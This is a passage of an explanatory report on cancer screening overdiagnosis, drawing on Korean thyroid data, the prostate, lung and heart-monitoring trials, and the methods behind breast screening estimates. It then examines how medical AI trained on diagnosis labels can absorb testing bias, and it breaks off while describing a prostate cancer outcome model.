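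About 93% of the patients had surgery. Each year, the number of people who needed care for lasting surgical complications, either damage to the glands that control blood calcium or vocal cord paralysis, was 14% to 21% of the number newly diagnosed. Kang and colleagues' yearly figures add up to about 55,000 people with these complications from 2006 to 2015. Some had dangerous cancers and needed the operation, but with diagnoses nearly tripling and deaths flat, many probably did not.

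A real increase in thyroid cancer is hard to rule out without a comparison group. The American Thyroid Association, summarising a Korean study, notes that cancers found outside screening also rose, by 18.7%. A rise of that size would explain only a small part of the total increase.

Diagnoses then fell to 25,165 in 2015. They began falling before overdiagnosis became a public controversy in 2014, and Oh and colleagues suggest that new guidelines on examining thyroid nodules started the decline. There were 331 deaths in 2015, slightly fewer than when diagnoses peaked.

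Kim, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Thyroid cancer-specific mortality during 2005–2018 in Korea, aftermath of the overdiagnosis issue*, report that thyroid cancer killed 0.76 per 1,000 patients per year among those diagnosed in 2013 and 2.70 among those diagnosed in 2018. Death rates among patients rise when fewer people with harmless tumours are diagnosed. Diagnoses had nearly halved, which would almost double the rate even if the same number of people died. The 2018 patients also had less than two years of follow-up, and early deaths raise the yearly rate more when follow-up is short. Kim and colleagues worry that doctors may now be missing dangerous cancers, but deaths within a year of diagnosis allow a fairer comparison. On that measure, patients from 2015–2018 resembled those from 2005–2011, and only those from the peak years of 2012–2014 did better. In the population as a whole, thyroid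 cancer deaths kept falling into the late 2010s, according to earlier studies that Kim and colleagues cite.

The decline in diagnoses has not lasted. *Epidemiological Trends, Inter-Cancer Correlations, and Incidence Projections for 61 Cancer Types* gives 35,440 new cases for 2023, about ten times the 1999 figure.

### Prostate cancer: fewer deaths, many more patients

The European Randomized Study of Screening for Prostate Cancer (ERSPC) followed 162,236 men in eight countries, aged 55 to 69 when they joined. It invited 72,888 of them to repeated PSA tests, usually every four years, and did not invite the other 89,348. Roobol, de Vos and colleagues (2025) report in *European Study of Prostate Cancer Screening* that after 23 years, prostate cancer mortality was 13% lower among the men invited. According to Universimed, a medical news service, about 1.4% of them had died of prostate cancer,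 compared with 1.6% of the men not invited. That is one prostate cancer death averted for every 456 men invited.

The same abstract gives one death averted "for every 12 men" diagnosed. The 12 must be extra diagnoses, beyond those that would have occurred without an invitation to screening. The ASCO Post's *Extended ERSPC Analysis Demonstrates Long-Term Mortality Benefit of PSA Screening* reports that doctors diagnosed prostate cancer in 14% of the screening group and 12% of the control group. Among 456 invited men, 14% is about 64 diagnoses, well above 12. Twelve in 456 is 2.6%, which is consistent with the difference between the rounded percentages.

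At 16 years, screening had averted one death for every 628 men invited and every 18 extra diagnoses. Between the two reports, averted deaths per 1,000 men invited rose from 1.6 to 2.2, while extra diagnoses fell from about 29 to 26. Most of the improvement therefore came from averting deaths that take decades to occur. Not all 26 extra patients were necessarily overdiagnosed, because some might still have developed symptoms later. Some men in the control group also had PSA tests, which hides part of both the benefit and the overdiagnosis.

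Derek Rosario, a urological surgeon who advises the UK National Screening Committee, points out in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to 23 year follow up data* that about half the men in each group had died of any cause by then. With that many deaths, a trial of this size can't reliably detect a change of 0.22 percentage points, because chance alone typically shifts the difference between the groups by about 0.25 points. The similar death rates therefore aren't good evidence that screening failed to lengthen lives.

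A single test has a smaller effect. The British CAP trial randomised 573 general practices, with 415,357 eligible men aged 50 to 69, and invited the men at half of them to one PSA test. *Prostate-Specific Antigen Screening and 15-Year Prostate Cancer Mortality* (Martin, Turner and colleagues, 2024) reports 12,013 diagnoses and 1,199 prostate cancer deaths in the invited group, and 12,958 diagnoses and 1,451 deaths in the somewhat larger control group. In the invited group, 7.08% of men were diagnosed and 0.69% died of the disease, compared with 6.94% and 0.78% in the control group. The difference in deaths is about one averted for every 1,100 men invited. Only around 36% of the invited men took the test, according to the trial's ten-year report, so the benefit for those who did may have been larger.

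The diagnosis rates in CAP had almost converged after 15 years. From the remaining gap, Brentnall and colleagues estimate that 11.7% of the cancers found by the test would not otherwise have been diagnosed in that time (confidence interval 0% to 26.7%).

Men in the same programme also provided some of the best evidence on the harms of treatment. The ProtecT trial randomly assigned 1,643 men with cancers found by PSA testing to surgery, radiotherapy or active monitoring, in which doctors repeat the tests and treat if the disease appears to progress. *Patient-Reported Outcomes after Monitoring, Surgery, or Radiotherapy for Prostate Cancer* (Donovan, Hamdy and colleagues, 2016) reports the side effects the men described. Six months after joining, 46% of the surgery group used pads for incontinence, compared with 4% of the monitoring group. About two thirds of the men had erections firm enough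 for intercourse before treatment. At six months, only 12% of the surgery group did, compared with 22% after radiotherapy and 52% under monitoring. The gap between the groups narrowed later, partly because many monitored men eventually had treatment, but after six years 17% of the surgery group still used pads, compared with 8% of the monitoring group.

About 3% of the men in ProtecT had died of prostate cancer after 15 years, whichever option they were given. Monitoring can therefore avoid much of the harm of overdiagnosis, and doctors use it far more now than when ERSPC began. The balance of benefit and harm in a modern programme could be better than 12 extra diagnoses per death averted suggests, although several specialists quoted by the Science Media Centre want trials to confirm this.

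The benefit also depends on continued testing. Anssi Auvinen, one of ERSPC's principal investigators, told Tampere University that the effect starts to wane when screening stops and "largely disappears within nine years".

### Lung cancer again, with a better scan

The Mayo trial found only that X-rays every four months were no better than occasional ones, which left open whether early detection of lung cancer could help. Low-dose CT shows much smaller tumours than X-rays do. In the National Lung Screening Trial (NLST), American researchers randomly assigned 53,452 heavy smokers and former smokers aged 55 to 74 to three yearly screens with either CT or a chest X-ray. The first results, in 2011, showed 20% lower lung cancer mortality in the CT group.

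*Lung Cancer Incidence and Mortality with Extended Follow-up* (National Lung Screening Trial Research Team, 2019) reports 1,147 lung cancer deaths in the CT group and 1,236 in the X-ray group after about 12 years. The reduction had shrunk to 8%, at the edge of statistical significance. But people in both groups had kept developing new cancers after the last scan, and deaths from those cancers lower the percentage reduction without changing the difference in deaths between the groups. That difference was 3.3 deaths per 1,000 people, or one death averted per 303 people screened, close to the original estimate of one per 320. CT screening had therefore prevented these deaths, or at least delayed them for years.

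The apparent overdiagnosis shrank much more, from 18% of the cancers found by CT to 3.1%, according to AuntMinnie, a radiology news site. Much of the original 18% was lead time, because CT had found some cancers a few years before they would have surfaced anyway. As those cancers appeared in the X-ray group after screening ended, the CT group's surplus of diagnoses fell to 20 (1,701 against 1,681). The exception was bronchioloalveolar carcinoma, a slow-growing lung tumour, for which the team estimated that 79% of the cases CT found were overdiagnosed.

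Grannis (2026), in *The myth of cancer overdiagnosis*, cites NLST to dispute a 2007 suggestion by researchers that up to 80% of lung cancers found by CT might be overdiagnosed. The trial makes 80% look far too high, but it is compatible with a wide range of lower rates. With nearly 3,400 cancers in total, chance could easily move a surplus of 20 by 100 in either direction, so the trial doesn't rule out even the original 18%. The comparison group had X-rays, so the difference between the groups doesn't include any overdiagnosis that X-rays also cause.

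The Dutch-Belgian NELSON trial avoided that last problem by leaving its comparison group unscreened. The NLST team cites preliminary figures of 26% lower lung cancer mortality in men and 39% lower in women. The final report, *Reduced Lung-Cancer Mortality with Volume CT Screening in a Randomized Trial* (de Koning, van der Aalst and colleagues, 2020), gives a 24% reduction in men. Over ten years, the 6,583 men offered four CT scans had 5.58 lung cancer diagnoses and 2.50 lung cancer deaths per 1,000 per year, compared with 4.91 and 3.30 among 6,612 controls. The result in women was similar but uncertain because the trial included far fewer of them. The screened men still had a 14% higher rate of diagnosis, and lead time may again explain part of the difference.

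### Continuous monitoring of the heart

Something similar can happen outside cancer when doctors measure more often. Atrial fibrillation is an irregular heartbeat that can cause clots to form in the heart and travel to the brain. Anticoagulants, which hinder clotting, greatly reduce the risk of stroke in patients diagnosed in ordinary care. Many people have brief episodes that they never notice and that a short recording at a clinic would usually miss.

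The Danish LOOP trial tested whether finding these episodes would prevent strokes (Svendsen, Diederichsen and colleagues, 2021, *Implantable loop recorder detection of atrial fibrillation to prevent stroke*). It enrolled 6,004 people aged 70 to 90 who had another risk factor for stroke but no known fibrillation. Of these, 1,501 received a continuous heart monitor implanted under the skin and 4,503 received usual care. Doctors recommended anticoagulants if the monitor recorded an episode of six minutes or longer.

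After a little over five years, 31.8% of the monitored group had been diagnosed with atrial fibrillation, compared with 12.2% of the controls, and 29.7% had started anticoagulants, compared with 13.1%. Strokes or clots in other arteries occurred in 4.5% of the monitored group and 5.6% of the controls. That difference could be due to chance, since the confidence interval runs from a 39% reduction to a 5% increase. Major bleeding, the main danger of anticoagulants, occurred in 4.3% of the monitored group and 3.5% of the controls, a difference that could also be due to chance.

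LOOP leaves open whether monitoring prevents strokes. A larger trial might confirm a reduction of a fifth, which would be valuable. But even if the whole difference were real, doctors would have made about 18 extra diagnoses for each stroke prevented. Short episodes that only a continuous monitor can catch probably carry less risk than the fibrillation doctors used to find, so treating patients who have only these episodes probably helps them less.

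### Why estimates for breast screening differ so much

Published estimates of overdiagnosis in breast screening range from near 0% to over 50%. Some of the disagreement is about facts, but a surprising amount comes from differences in how researchers calculate the percentage.

Suppose that without screening, 1,000 women in a population would be diagnosed with breast cancer, 600 of them between the ages of 50 and 69 and 400 later. With screening from 50 to 69, 750 women are diagnosed at those ages and 310 later. Of the 150 extra diagnoses between 50 and 69, 90 would have been made later without screening, and the other 60 are overdiagnoses. Researchers could report this overdiagnosis in several ways.

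| Calculation | Result |
|---|---|
| Extra diagnoses at 50–69, ignoring the later drop (150 of 600) | 25% |
| Overdiagnosed women as a share of cancers expected at 50–69 (60 of 600) | 10% |
| Overdiagnosed women as a share of cancers found at 50–69 (60 of 750) | 8% |
| Overdiagnosed women as a share of all cancers expected from 50 onwards (60 of 1,000) | 6% |

All four calculations assume we know there would have been 600 cancers at those ages without screening. The first calculation would give 50% if researchers believed the number was 500, and 0% if they believed it was 750.

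The excess-incidence method requires an estimate of how many cancers would have been diagnosed without screening, usually based on trends before screening began or on regions without it. Bleyer and Welch (2012), in *Effect of Three Decades of Screening Mammography on Breast-Cancer Incidence*, took American rates from 1976–1978 as their baseline, assumed they would grow by 0.25% a year, and concluded that about 31% of the breast cancers diagnosed in 2008, more than 70,000, were overdiagnosed. Daniel Kopans, a Harvard radiologist, disputed both the baseline and the growth rate in *New NEJM paper offers rehash on 'overdiagnosis'* (2016). In 1974, the wives of the US president and vice president were diagnosed with breast cancer, and many women rushed to have mammograms. Kopans argues that this left unusually few cancers to find in 1976–1978. He also cites Connecticut records in which invasive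 breast cancer had increased by 1% a year since 1940.

Kopans's second point makes a large difference. Over 31 years, growth of 0.25% a year raises a baseline of 100 to 108, and growth of 1% raises it to 136. If the observed figure were 130, the first assumption would imply a large excess and the second would imply none. The assumption also affects how to interpret the steady incidence of metastatic cancer, which Welch and his co-authors took as a sign that mammography did little to prevent advanced disease. Kopans replies that this incidence should have risen along with the underlying risk, so a steady rate amounts to a large decline.

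Nobody can observe what American rates would have been without mammography, so the trend alone can't settle this argument. Extending the Connecticut trend to 2008 is as much an assumption as the one Kopans criticises. He is right that the analysis had no data on which women had mammograms. He also objects that no one has ever seen an invasive cancer found by mammography disappear, but overdiagnosis doesn't require that, and doctors have little chance to see it because they treat nearly all such cancers.

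Ryser and colleagues used the other main method, modelling. Modellers estimate how quickly tumours start, how long they stay detectable and how many never progress, choosing values that reproduce the cancers found at and between screens. They then calculate how many women would have died before having symptoms. Modelling adjusts for lead time directly and needs no long-term trend, but it is hard to tell from screening data alone whether a tumour is growing very slowly or has stopped. That is why Ryser and colleagues' split between indolent and progressive tumours was so uncertain.

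In a randomised trial, the control group provides the baseline for estimating overdiagnosis. An independent British panel led by the epidemiologist Michael Marmot used three trials that did not screen the control group at the end, since doing so would have caused overdiagnosis there too. Its 2012 report, *The benefits and harms of breast cancer screening*, estimates overdiagnosis at 11% when it divides the excess cancers in the screened group by all cancers diagnosed during the whole follow-up, and at 19% when it uses only those diagnosed during the screening period.

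In *Estimations of overdiagnosis in breast cancer screening*, Chaltiel and Hill prefer observational studies that track individual women, which tend to give low estimates. Alexandra Barratt and three other researchers object in a published response that this sets aside the best evidence in favour of a weaker kind. They argue that women who attend screening differ from those who don't, and that knowing each woman's history does not remove the resulting bias or guarantee a proper adjustment for lead time. Their argument about method is persuasive, but the three trials began in the 1970s and 1980s, and both mammography and its interpretation have changed since.

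Both ends of the published range of overdiagnosis estimates are hard to reconcile with the trials, and 10% to 20% of cancers diagnosed during the screening years seems most plausible. Even modest differences between estimates affect the case for screening. The Euroscreen estimates imply about one overdiagnosed woman for every two deaths prevented, while the Marmot panel's imply three for every death prevented.

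### What separated the programmes that saved lives

The figures below are calculated from the numbers above. Each is the difference between the screened and comparison groups per 1,000 people offered the test, which makes the results easier to compare.

| Programme | Extra diagnoses | Change in deaths from the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Neuroblastoma, Quebec | 0.1 | No clear change |
| Mayo Lung Project, about 20 years | 18 | 7 more (may be chance) |
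| ERSPC, 23 years | 26 | 2.2 fewer |
| CAP, 15 years | 1.4 | 0.9 fewer |
| NLST, 12 years | 0.8 | 3.3 fewer |
| NELSON (men), 10 years | 6 | 8 fewer |
| LOOP, 5 years | 196 | 11 fewer strokes or other clots (may be chance) |

Neither the number of extra diagnoses nor survival after diagnosis shows whether a screening trial prevented deaths. ERSPC produced more extra diagnoses than the Mayo Lung Project and still prevented deaths. Survival after diagnosis rose sharply in the Mayo trial, but deaths did not fall.

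A better guide is whether screening found dangerous disease while treatment could still change its course. In NLST, 468 people in the CT group had stage IV lung cancer, compared with 597 in the X-ray group, so CT had caught some cancers before they spread. Neuroblastoma screening did not change the number of advanced cases, because most of the tumours it found were not the deadly ones. However, late-stage diagnoses can fall without a fall in deaths, as happened in UKCTOCS, a British trial of ovarian cancer screening.

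The number of deaths screening can prevent also depends on how often the disease kills the people tested. In the NLST comparison group, lung cancer killed 46 of every 1,000 participants, so even a modest reduction prevented several deaths per 1,000. Neuroblastoma kills about 4 in 100,000 children, so a test that prevented half of those deaths would have to be given to 50,000 children to save one.

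## What does an AI system learn when its training labels are diagnoses?

Trials that count deaths can take decades and require tens of thousands of participants. Developers of medical AI usually train it on hospitals' existing records of who received a diagnosis.

A cancer diagnosis gets into those records through a series of steps. A patient has a test, a doctor sees something suspicious and takes a sample, a pathologist examines it under a microscope and decides whether it is cancer, and someone enters a code. The process can stop at any step. If a man never has a PSA test, or his doctor decides against a biopsy, he goes into the training data as healthy, even if he has prostate cancer.

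Dangerous cancers mostly reach the records anyway, because they cause symptoms. Harmless ones get there only if someone looks. Suppose that a share a of some group have a cancer that will cause symptoms during the study period, a share h have a harmless cancer that a test could find, and doctors find a share s of the harmless ones. The share of the group with a diagnosis is then

a + h × s.

A model that predicts diagnoses estimates this sum. It can't separate the two parts because both carry the same label. The value of s depends on how often people have tests and how hard their doctors look.

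### Groups that have more tests

Two hypothetical groups each contain 10,000 men, of whom 1% have a prostate cancer that will cause symptoms and 4% have a harmless one. The men in the first group have a father or brother with the disease, so they have more tests, and doctors find 60% of their harmless cancers. In the second group doctors find 20%. Including the 100 dangerous cancers in each group, the first has 340 diagnoses and the second has 180. A model trained on these records would correctly predict that men in the first group are 1.9 times as likely to receive a diagnosis, although dangerous cancers are equally common in both groups.

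If doctors respond to the prediction by testing the first group more, and find 80% of the harmless cancers, that group will have 420 diagnoses. A model retrained on the new records will estimate the ratio at 2.3. Nothing about the men has changed, but family history now looks like a stronger risk factor, and using it raises the model's AUROC measured against diagnoses.

Welch and Otis Brawley, then chief medical officer of the American Cancer Society, described this loop in 2018, without reference to AI. They call a cancer scrutiny-dependent if doctors find more cases when they look harder, and a larger share of those cases are harmless. PBS's *Too many cancer screens skew how we understand risk factors, study says* gives their examples. A 2016 study concluded that researchers had overestimated the prostate cancer risk from family history by nearly half. American women in the richest and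 best-educated fifth of neighbourhoods are twice as likely as others to be diagnosed with breast cancer, and searches for an environmental cause found none. Women are diagnosed with thyroid cancer about three times as often as men, but die of it at almost the same rate.

These examples vary in strength. Even after a large correction, family history remains a real risk factor for prostate cancer. Equal death rates from thyroid cancer could also arise if women got the disease more often but survived it better. Tancredi, Cullati and Chiolero (2023), in *Screening and Surveillance Bias in Cancer*, add melanoma and kidney cancer to the list and point out that both explanations can be true. For example, obesity may cause some cancers, and obese people also see doctors more often, which gives doctors more chances to find cancers. Tancredi and colleagues recommend tracking deaths or stage 3 and 4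 cancers instead, because these depend less on how intensively doctors look for cancer.

This problem is hard for developers to notice. In *Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?* (2017), Mullainathan and Obermeyer point out that health data measure both inputs and outcomes imperfectly, so algorithms can reproduce or magnify existing errors. In *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B* (2021), they argue that bias from a mismeasured proxy is harder to detect than other kinds. One reason is that developers usually take the evaluation labels from the same records as the training labels, so a model scores well for having learned which patients get tested.

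### Disease without a diagnosis code

Diagnosis labels also miss people who are ill. To measure how many, researchers need a test that everyone took, whether or not a doctor thought it necessary. UK Biobank, a research project with about 500,000 British volunteers, took blood from them when they enrolled between 2006 and 2010. *The Label Is Not the Disease* (Jeong, Anand and colleagues, 2026) compared the blood results of 186,449 participants with their medical records.

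| | Diabetes | Chronic kidney disease | Anaemia |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with blood values in the disease range who had no record of the condition | 19% | 32% | 62% |
| Of these, recorded within five years | 81% | 55% | 31% |
| Recorded within a year of a first abnormal result in primary care | 81% | 37% | 38% |

The third row suggests that a lack of testing is only part of the explanation. Most people with an abnormal kidney or haemoglobin result from their own general practice still had no recorded diagnosis a year later. Some of their doctors may have judged that a borderline value didn't need one.

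Jeong and colleagues then trained models to choose which people without a recorded diagnosis should have a blood test. All the models used the same information from people's earlier records, but some were trained to predict recorded diagnoses and others to predict blood results. When each model picked the top 10% for testing, those trained on diagnoses found 26% fewer people with diabetes-range values than those trained on blood results. The shortfall was 23% for kidney disease and 29% for anaemia. To find one case of anaemia, the model trained on diagnoses needed 15 tests and the model trained on blood results needed 11, while random testing would have needed 33.

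For diabetes, the choice of label mattered mainly for non-white participants. The model trained on records picked 26% of them for testing and found 32% of their cases, while the model trained on blood results picked 74% and found 89%. About 3% of those picked by each model had diabetes-range values. Part of the difference may come from the blood measure, since South Asian and Black people can have higher readings than white people with the same blood sugar level.

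Jeong and colleagues tried four types of training label. For anaemia, the model trained to predict who would receive a diagnosis in the following five years was the best at predicting later diagnoses and the worst at detecting people whose haemoglobin was low at enrolment. A developer who compared the models in the usual way, by how well they predicted later diagnoses, would have chosen this one. For diabetes, which doctors record quickly and almost completely, later diagnoses were a reasonable proxy.

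This is evidence of missed disease, the opposite error from overdiagnosis. But an abnormal blood value is also a proxy. When UK Biobank remeasured some participants a few years later, only 26% of those with unrecorded anaemia-range values were still in that range. Jeong and colleagues could not estimate whether finding these people would have improved their health. Better-off people were also not always more likely to have a record. Among people with unrecorded anaemia-range values, those in the most deprived fifth were 11 percentage points more likely than those in the least deprived fifth to have a record within five years. Developers therefore can't assume the direction of the bias in a given disease.

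### What the pathologist can't see

More testing and better record-keeping would fix some of these errors, but doctors still could not tell which cancers are harmless. In 2019 Welch and Adewole Adamson, a dermatologist, argued in the New England Journal of Medicine that early cancer has no gold standard. Healthcare IT News quotes their view that "there is no single right answer" to what constitutes cancer. Doctors want to know whether a tumour will cause symptoms or death, which depends on how it develops, but a pathologist sees its cells at only one moment.

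Adamson and Welch wrote *Using artificial intelligence to diagnose cancer could mean unnecessary treatment* in the Miami Herald just after Google Health reported a system that outperformed radiologists at finding breast cancer on mammograms. The system's labels came from pathologists who examined biopsies taken after abnormal mammograms. Adamson and Welch expect such systems to find subtler abnormalities, which will lead to more biopsies and require pathologists to judge subtler changes in the cells. Pathologists seldom disagree about large, obvious cancers but disagree much more about small, early ones. A more sensitive system would therefore send them more of the cases they judge least reliably.

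*Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* (Li and Wang, 2026) reports that pathologists classify 15% to 30% of needle samples from thyroid nodules as indeterminate. Surgery can settle many of these cases because it lets a pathologist see whether the tumour has invaded the surrounding tissue, but this doesn't show whether the patient needed the operation. Li and Wang warn that a model trained to recognise cancer in tissue may learn to find cancers that would never have caused harm.

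Adamson and Welch propose a third label. A diverse panel of pathologists would examine every biopsy in the training set and label it "cancer" if all of them called it cancer, "not cancer" if none did, and "disagreement" otherwise. Riboldi (2020) writes in *Artificial intelligence is prone to overdiagnosis* that a "disagreement" label might lead the pathologist to take another look and the oncologist to treat the patient less aggressively.

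The proposal would preserve information that a yes-or-no label loses, but the size of the middle category would depend on the panel. If each pathologist independently has a 90% chance of calling a given sample cancer, a panel of three will disagree about it 27% of the time and a panel of ten 65% of the time. Adamson and Welch also think that patients should be more optimistic about an early cancer if pathologists disagreed about it. That is plausible, but confirming it would require following such patients. A panel can also agree unanimously on a cancer that would never have caused symptoms, so the middle category would include only some of the overdiagnosed patients.

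### When AI helps to write the labels

Expert labels are expensive, so some developers use non-experts who work with AI assistance. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély, 2026), 51 Hungarian high-school students looked for osteoarthritis in 50 knee X-rays, once with an AI assistant and once without. The X-rays came from a public repository, and the assistant had learned from other X-rays and labels in it. The assistant raised the students' accuracy, measured against the repository's labels, from 60.4% to 65.3%.

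A radiologist and two trainee radiologists then graded the same X-rays without seeing the original labels. They put 23 of the 50 in the doubtful grade between healthy and diseased. On the other 27, AI assistance raised accuracy, measured against their grades, from 78.4% to 80.8%, a difference the main analysis couldn't distinguish from chance. Most of the original improvement had come from the 23 doubtful X-rays. Measured against the repository's labels, seeing the AI's answer raised accuracy by 7.7 percentage points on those and by 2.5 points on the rest.

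The panel's grades are not necessarily better than the repository's labels, because its three members often disagreed (kappa 0.18, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). On the 27 clear X-rays, the benefit was also small and non-significant when measured against the repository's labels, so the weaker result came mostly from leaving out doubtful X-rays. Baltay and colleagues found no sign that the model and the repository shared the same errors. Still, on X-rays that the panel could not classify, the assistant moved students towards the repository's answer. If a developer trained another model on the students' answers, these new labels would probably make the old ones look more certain than they were, though Baltay and colleagues did not test this.

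### Two models with the same labels

Suppose a test set contains 10 aggressive cancers, which will kill if untreated, and 30 indolent ones, which will never cause symptoms. All 40 are labeled "cancer". Two models produce the same number of false positives.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressive cancers found | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Indolent cancers found | 15 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| Sensitivity | 24 of 40 (60%) | 32 of 40 (80%) |

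Model B finds four fewer of the cancers that kill than Model A does and overdiagnoses 12 more people, yet it looks much better. If each model produces 100 false positives, B also has the higher positive predictive value, at 24% compared with 19% for A.

Training favours B for the same reason. A standard training algorithm penalises a missed indolent cancer as heavily as a missed aggressive one, so B's 12 extra indolent cancers outweigh A's 4 extra aggressive ones. A would score higher if the developer weighted each aggressive cancer more than three times as heavily as an indolent one. If finding an indolent cancer counted as a harm, A would score higher whatever the weight on aggressive cancers.

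In practice, nobody can fill in the first two rows of this table, because doctors can rarely tell which cancers are indolent. Stage and grade are a partial guide, and developers could at least label stage 0 and invasive breast tumours differently. Some developers have tried training on death or progression instead, which brings other difficulties. The example is deliberately extreme. Signs of aggressive and indolent cancers may overlap so much that a model that gets better at detecting one also gets better at detecting the other. But because of length bias, a training set of screen-detected cancers is likely to over-represent slow-growing ones.

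### Could consistent reading reduce overdiagnosis?

AI could also make doctors less likely to call a harmless abnormality cancer. Adamson (2021) acknowledges in *AI Could Aid Cancer Diagnosis, but Caution Is Needed* that AI could make diagnosis faster and more consistent. At present, whether a patient with a borderline biopsy is diagnosed with cancer can depend on which pathologist examines it.

Suppose three pathologists each see 100 similar borderline samples and call 10, 20 and 60 of them cancer, an average of 30%. Suppose also that they rank samples in the same order and differ only in how strict they are. A model that learns to reproduce their majority vote will call 20% cancer, because a sample needs two votes and the second-strictest pathologist decides. If the three had called 10, 50 and 60 cancer, the average would be 40% and the model would call 50%. Applying one consistent standard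 therefore reduces overcalling only if the median pathologist calls cancer less often than the average rate, or if someone deliberately sets a stricter threshold. A stricter threshold is easier to apply to one model than to hundreds of pathologists, but it could also lead to more missed cancers.

Better reading of scans could spare people a biopsy. Li and Wang describe ThyNet, a model that distinguishes benign from malignant thyroid nodules on ultrasound with an AUROC of 0.922, compared with 0.839 for radiologists. Using a simulation, its developers estimated that it would reduce the number of biopsies, but they did not observe this reduction in patients. But Riboldi notes that cheaper and faster reading may also encourage doctors to order more tests. In the first example above, a 50% rise in the number of borderline biopsies would return the number of cancer diagnoses to its original level.

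Consistent diagnoses can't show which cancers matter. *Physician viewpoint* in Becker's Hospital Review quotes Adamson and Welch's conclusion that machine learning "cannot solve the gold-standard problem, but it could further expose it."

### Clairity Breast

Clairity Breast, which American regulators authorised in 2025, is a commercial model that predicts diagnoses. It estimates a woman's risk of breast cancer over the next five years from an ordinary screening mammogram. It does not look for existing cancer, and it works separately from the radiologist's reading, according to AuntMinnie's *Clairity deploys AI for breast cancer risk prediction*. The developers trained it on 421,499 mammograms from 27 facilities, according to a press release from the Radiological Society of North America. Some of the women developed cancer within five years, which in practice means they were diagnosed with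 it.

*Even if AI can improve breast cancer risk prediction* (Schwitzer, 2026) reports that women in the United States can now buy the test for $249 without a doctor's order. A risk below 1.7% counts as average, 1.7% to 3% as intermediate, and anything above 3% as high. Women in the upper two groups may discuss extra screening or preventive drugs with their doctors.

The developers argue that current methods overlook most of the women who will get breast cancer. Fierce Healthcare's *FDA clears first AI tool for breast cancer risk prediction* reports that 85% of women with the disease have no family history of it and nearly half have no identifiable risk factor. Most screening guidelines are based on age, yet the Breast Cancer Research Foundation's *A Breakthrough in Breast Cancer Prevention* cites the company's finding that 37% of women in their 40s are at intermediate risk. The company checked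 the model on more than 77,000 mammograms from five screening centres, using five years of outcomes. Those years had passed before the product went on sale, so its scores are unlikely to have influenced who had extra tests.

Welch objects that the model predicts the wrong thing. He told the New York Times, as Schwitzer reports, that a useful AI test would predict who is likely to die from breast cancer, because those are the women doctors could help. Women with high scores will have more scans and biopsies, which can injure them and add to overdiagnosis. He says there is no evidence that this extra care will save lives. Kenny Lin, a family doctor also quoted by Schwitzer, adds that trials of the preventive drugs tamoxifen and raloxifene found fewer breast cancer diagnoses but no reduction in breast cancer deaths.

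Probably only a small share of the cancers the score predicts are overdiagnosed. Among 1,000 women with a five-year risk of 3%, about 30 will receive a diagnosis. If Ryser and colleagues' estimate of 15% applied to all of them, four or five would be overdiagnosed, and the cancers of the other 25 or so would have caused symptoms. But many of those 25 women would survive with ordinary screening and treatment, so extra tests can save only the few who would otherwise die.

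A risk score could reduce overdiagnosis if women at low risk had fewer mammograms. Debra Monticciolo, who chairs the American College of Radiology's breast cancer screening leadership group, warns against cutting back in the same New York Times article, because women with low scores can still get cancer. If everyone follows her advice, using the score can lead to more tests but not fewer.

More such products are arriving. In November 2026, regulators cleared DeepHealth's Mammo Risk, which also works with 3D mammograms (Hall, 2026, in *Mammography News*). A DeepHealth executive said that it enables care that "can truly save lives". As doctors order more scans for women with high scores, those women will receive more diagnoses, partly because of the scans, and the scores will look more accurate in later records. To check for this, developers would need to record who had extra tests because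 of a score, or compare the scores with later diagnoses of advanced cancer.

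## Would training on patient outcomes solve the problem?

Developers could label each training case with what later happened to the patient, such as death or the spread of a cancer. Most harmless tumours would then carry the label "survived", whatever the pathologist had called them. *Artificial intelligence for clinical decision support in neurology* (Pedersen, Verspoor and colleagues, 2020) discusses the Korean thyroid epidemic and argues that tools trained on outcomes avoid this kind of overdiagnosis. Such models can predict outcomes well, but outcomes also depend on treatment, so it is hard to learn from them which patients need treating.

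### The case for outcome data

A diagnosis can be a poor guide to what will happen to a patient. *Accuracy Is Not Risk* (Humpherys and Jones, 2026) gives an invented example of a patient with chest pain. An AI system assigns a probability of 52% to acid reflux, 18% to muscle pain, and 30% combined to three dangerous heart, lung and artery conditions. People with reflux have a 0.1% risk of death or cardiac arrest within 30 days, but this patient's risk is 5.6%, nearly all from the dangerous conditions. A system that reported only the most likely diagnosis would understate the risk more than fiftyfold.

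Kaul and Khurshid (2026), in *Position*, argue that medical AI neglects real treatment outcomes, meaning records that link a patient's treatment to what happened afterwards. They surveyed the training data of 20 general-purpose medical models. Most were language models trained on web pages, publications and clinical guidelines, and many were also trained on real patients' notes or scans. Only four, all small models built entirely from health records, had training data that included treatments together with their outcomes.

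Most tests of these models also don't use patient outcomes. An earlier review collected 4,609 clinical evaluations of language models, of which 789 were nominally about treatment. Kaul and Khurshid found that 702 of the 789 used guidelines or human opinion as the correct answer. Only 16 were reusable benchmarks that focused on treatment and used real outcomes.

Agreement with experts can be weak evidence that a model is right. In HealthBench, a benchmark from OpenAI, a language model and two clinicians judged whether each of 5,105 answers was factually accurate. The model agreed with clinicians about as often as clinicians agreed with each other. But those judgments are equally consistent with the model being right 66% of the time and with it always being right.

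Kaul and Khurshid want developers to train on long-term patient records and to test models against the results of randomised trials. Critics object that this would violate privacy, and Kaul and Khurshid reply that existing models already train on equally sensitive data. They concede that most record databases aren't ready for large-scale training and expect the shift to take years. Critics also point out that trials have dropouts and unrepresentative participants. Kaul and Khurshid answer that researchers can correct for known flaws in a trial's design. This seems optimistic, because correcting for dropouts requires knowing how the people who left differed from those who stayed.

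They mistakenly list low-dose CT for lung cancer among the screening tests that proved less worthwhile than expected. The trial they cite, the Mayo Lung Project, used X-rays. More importantly, the objections they answer don't include the main difficulty with patient records, which is that doctors chose who received which treatment. Testing against randomised trials would expose the resulting errors but wouldn't remove them.

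### Predicting the spread of prostate cancer

Prostate cancer has unusually good outcome data, because several trials followed men for more than a decade and kept their biopsy slides. In *Prostate cancer therapy personalization via multi-modal deep learning*, Esteva, Feng and colleagues (2022) used data from five randomised trials of radiotherapy, with 5,654 men and a median follow-up of 11.4 years. They first trained software to recognise patterns in small patches of the slide images, without outcome labels. They then trained a second program to combine these patterns with each man's age, PSA level, tumour stage and grade, using as labels whether the cancer had spread, or the man had died, within five or ten years.

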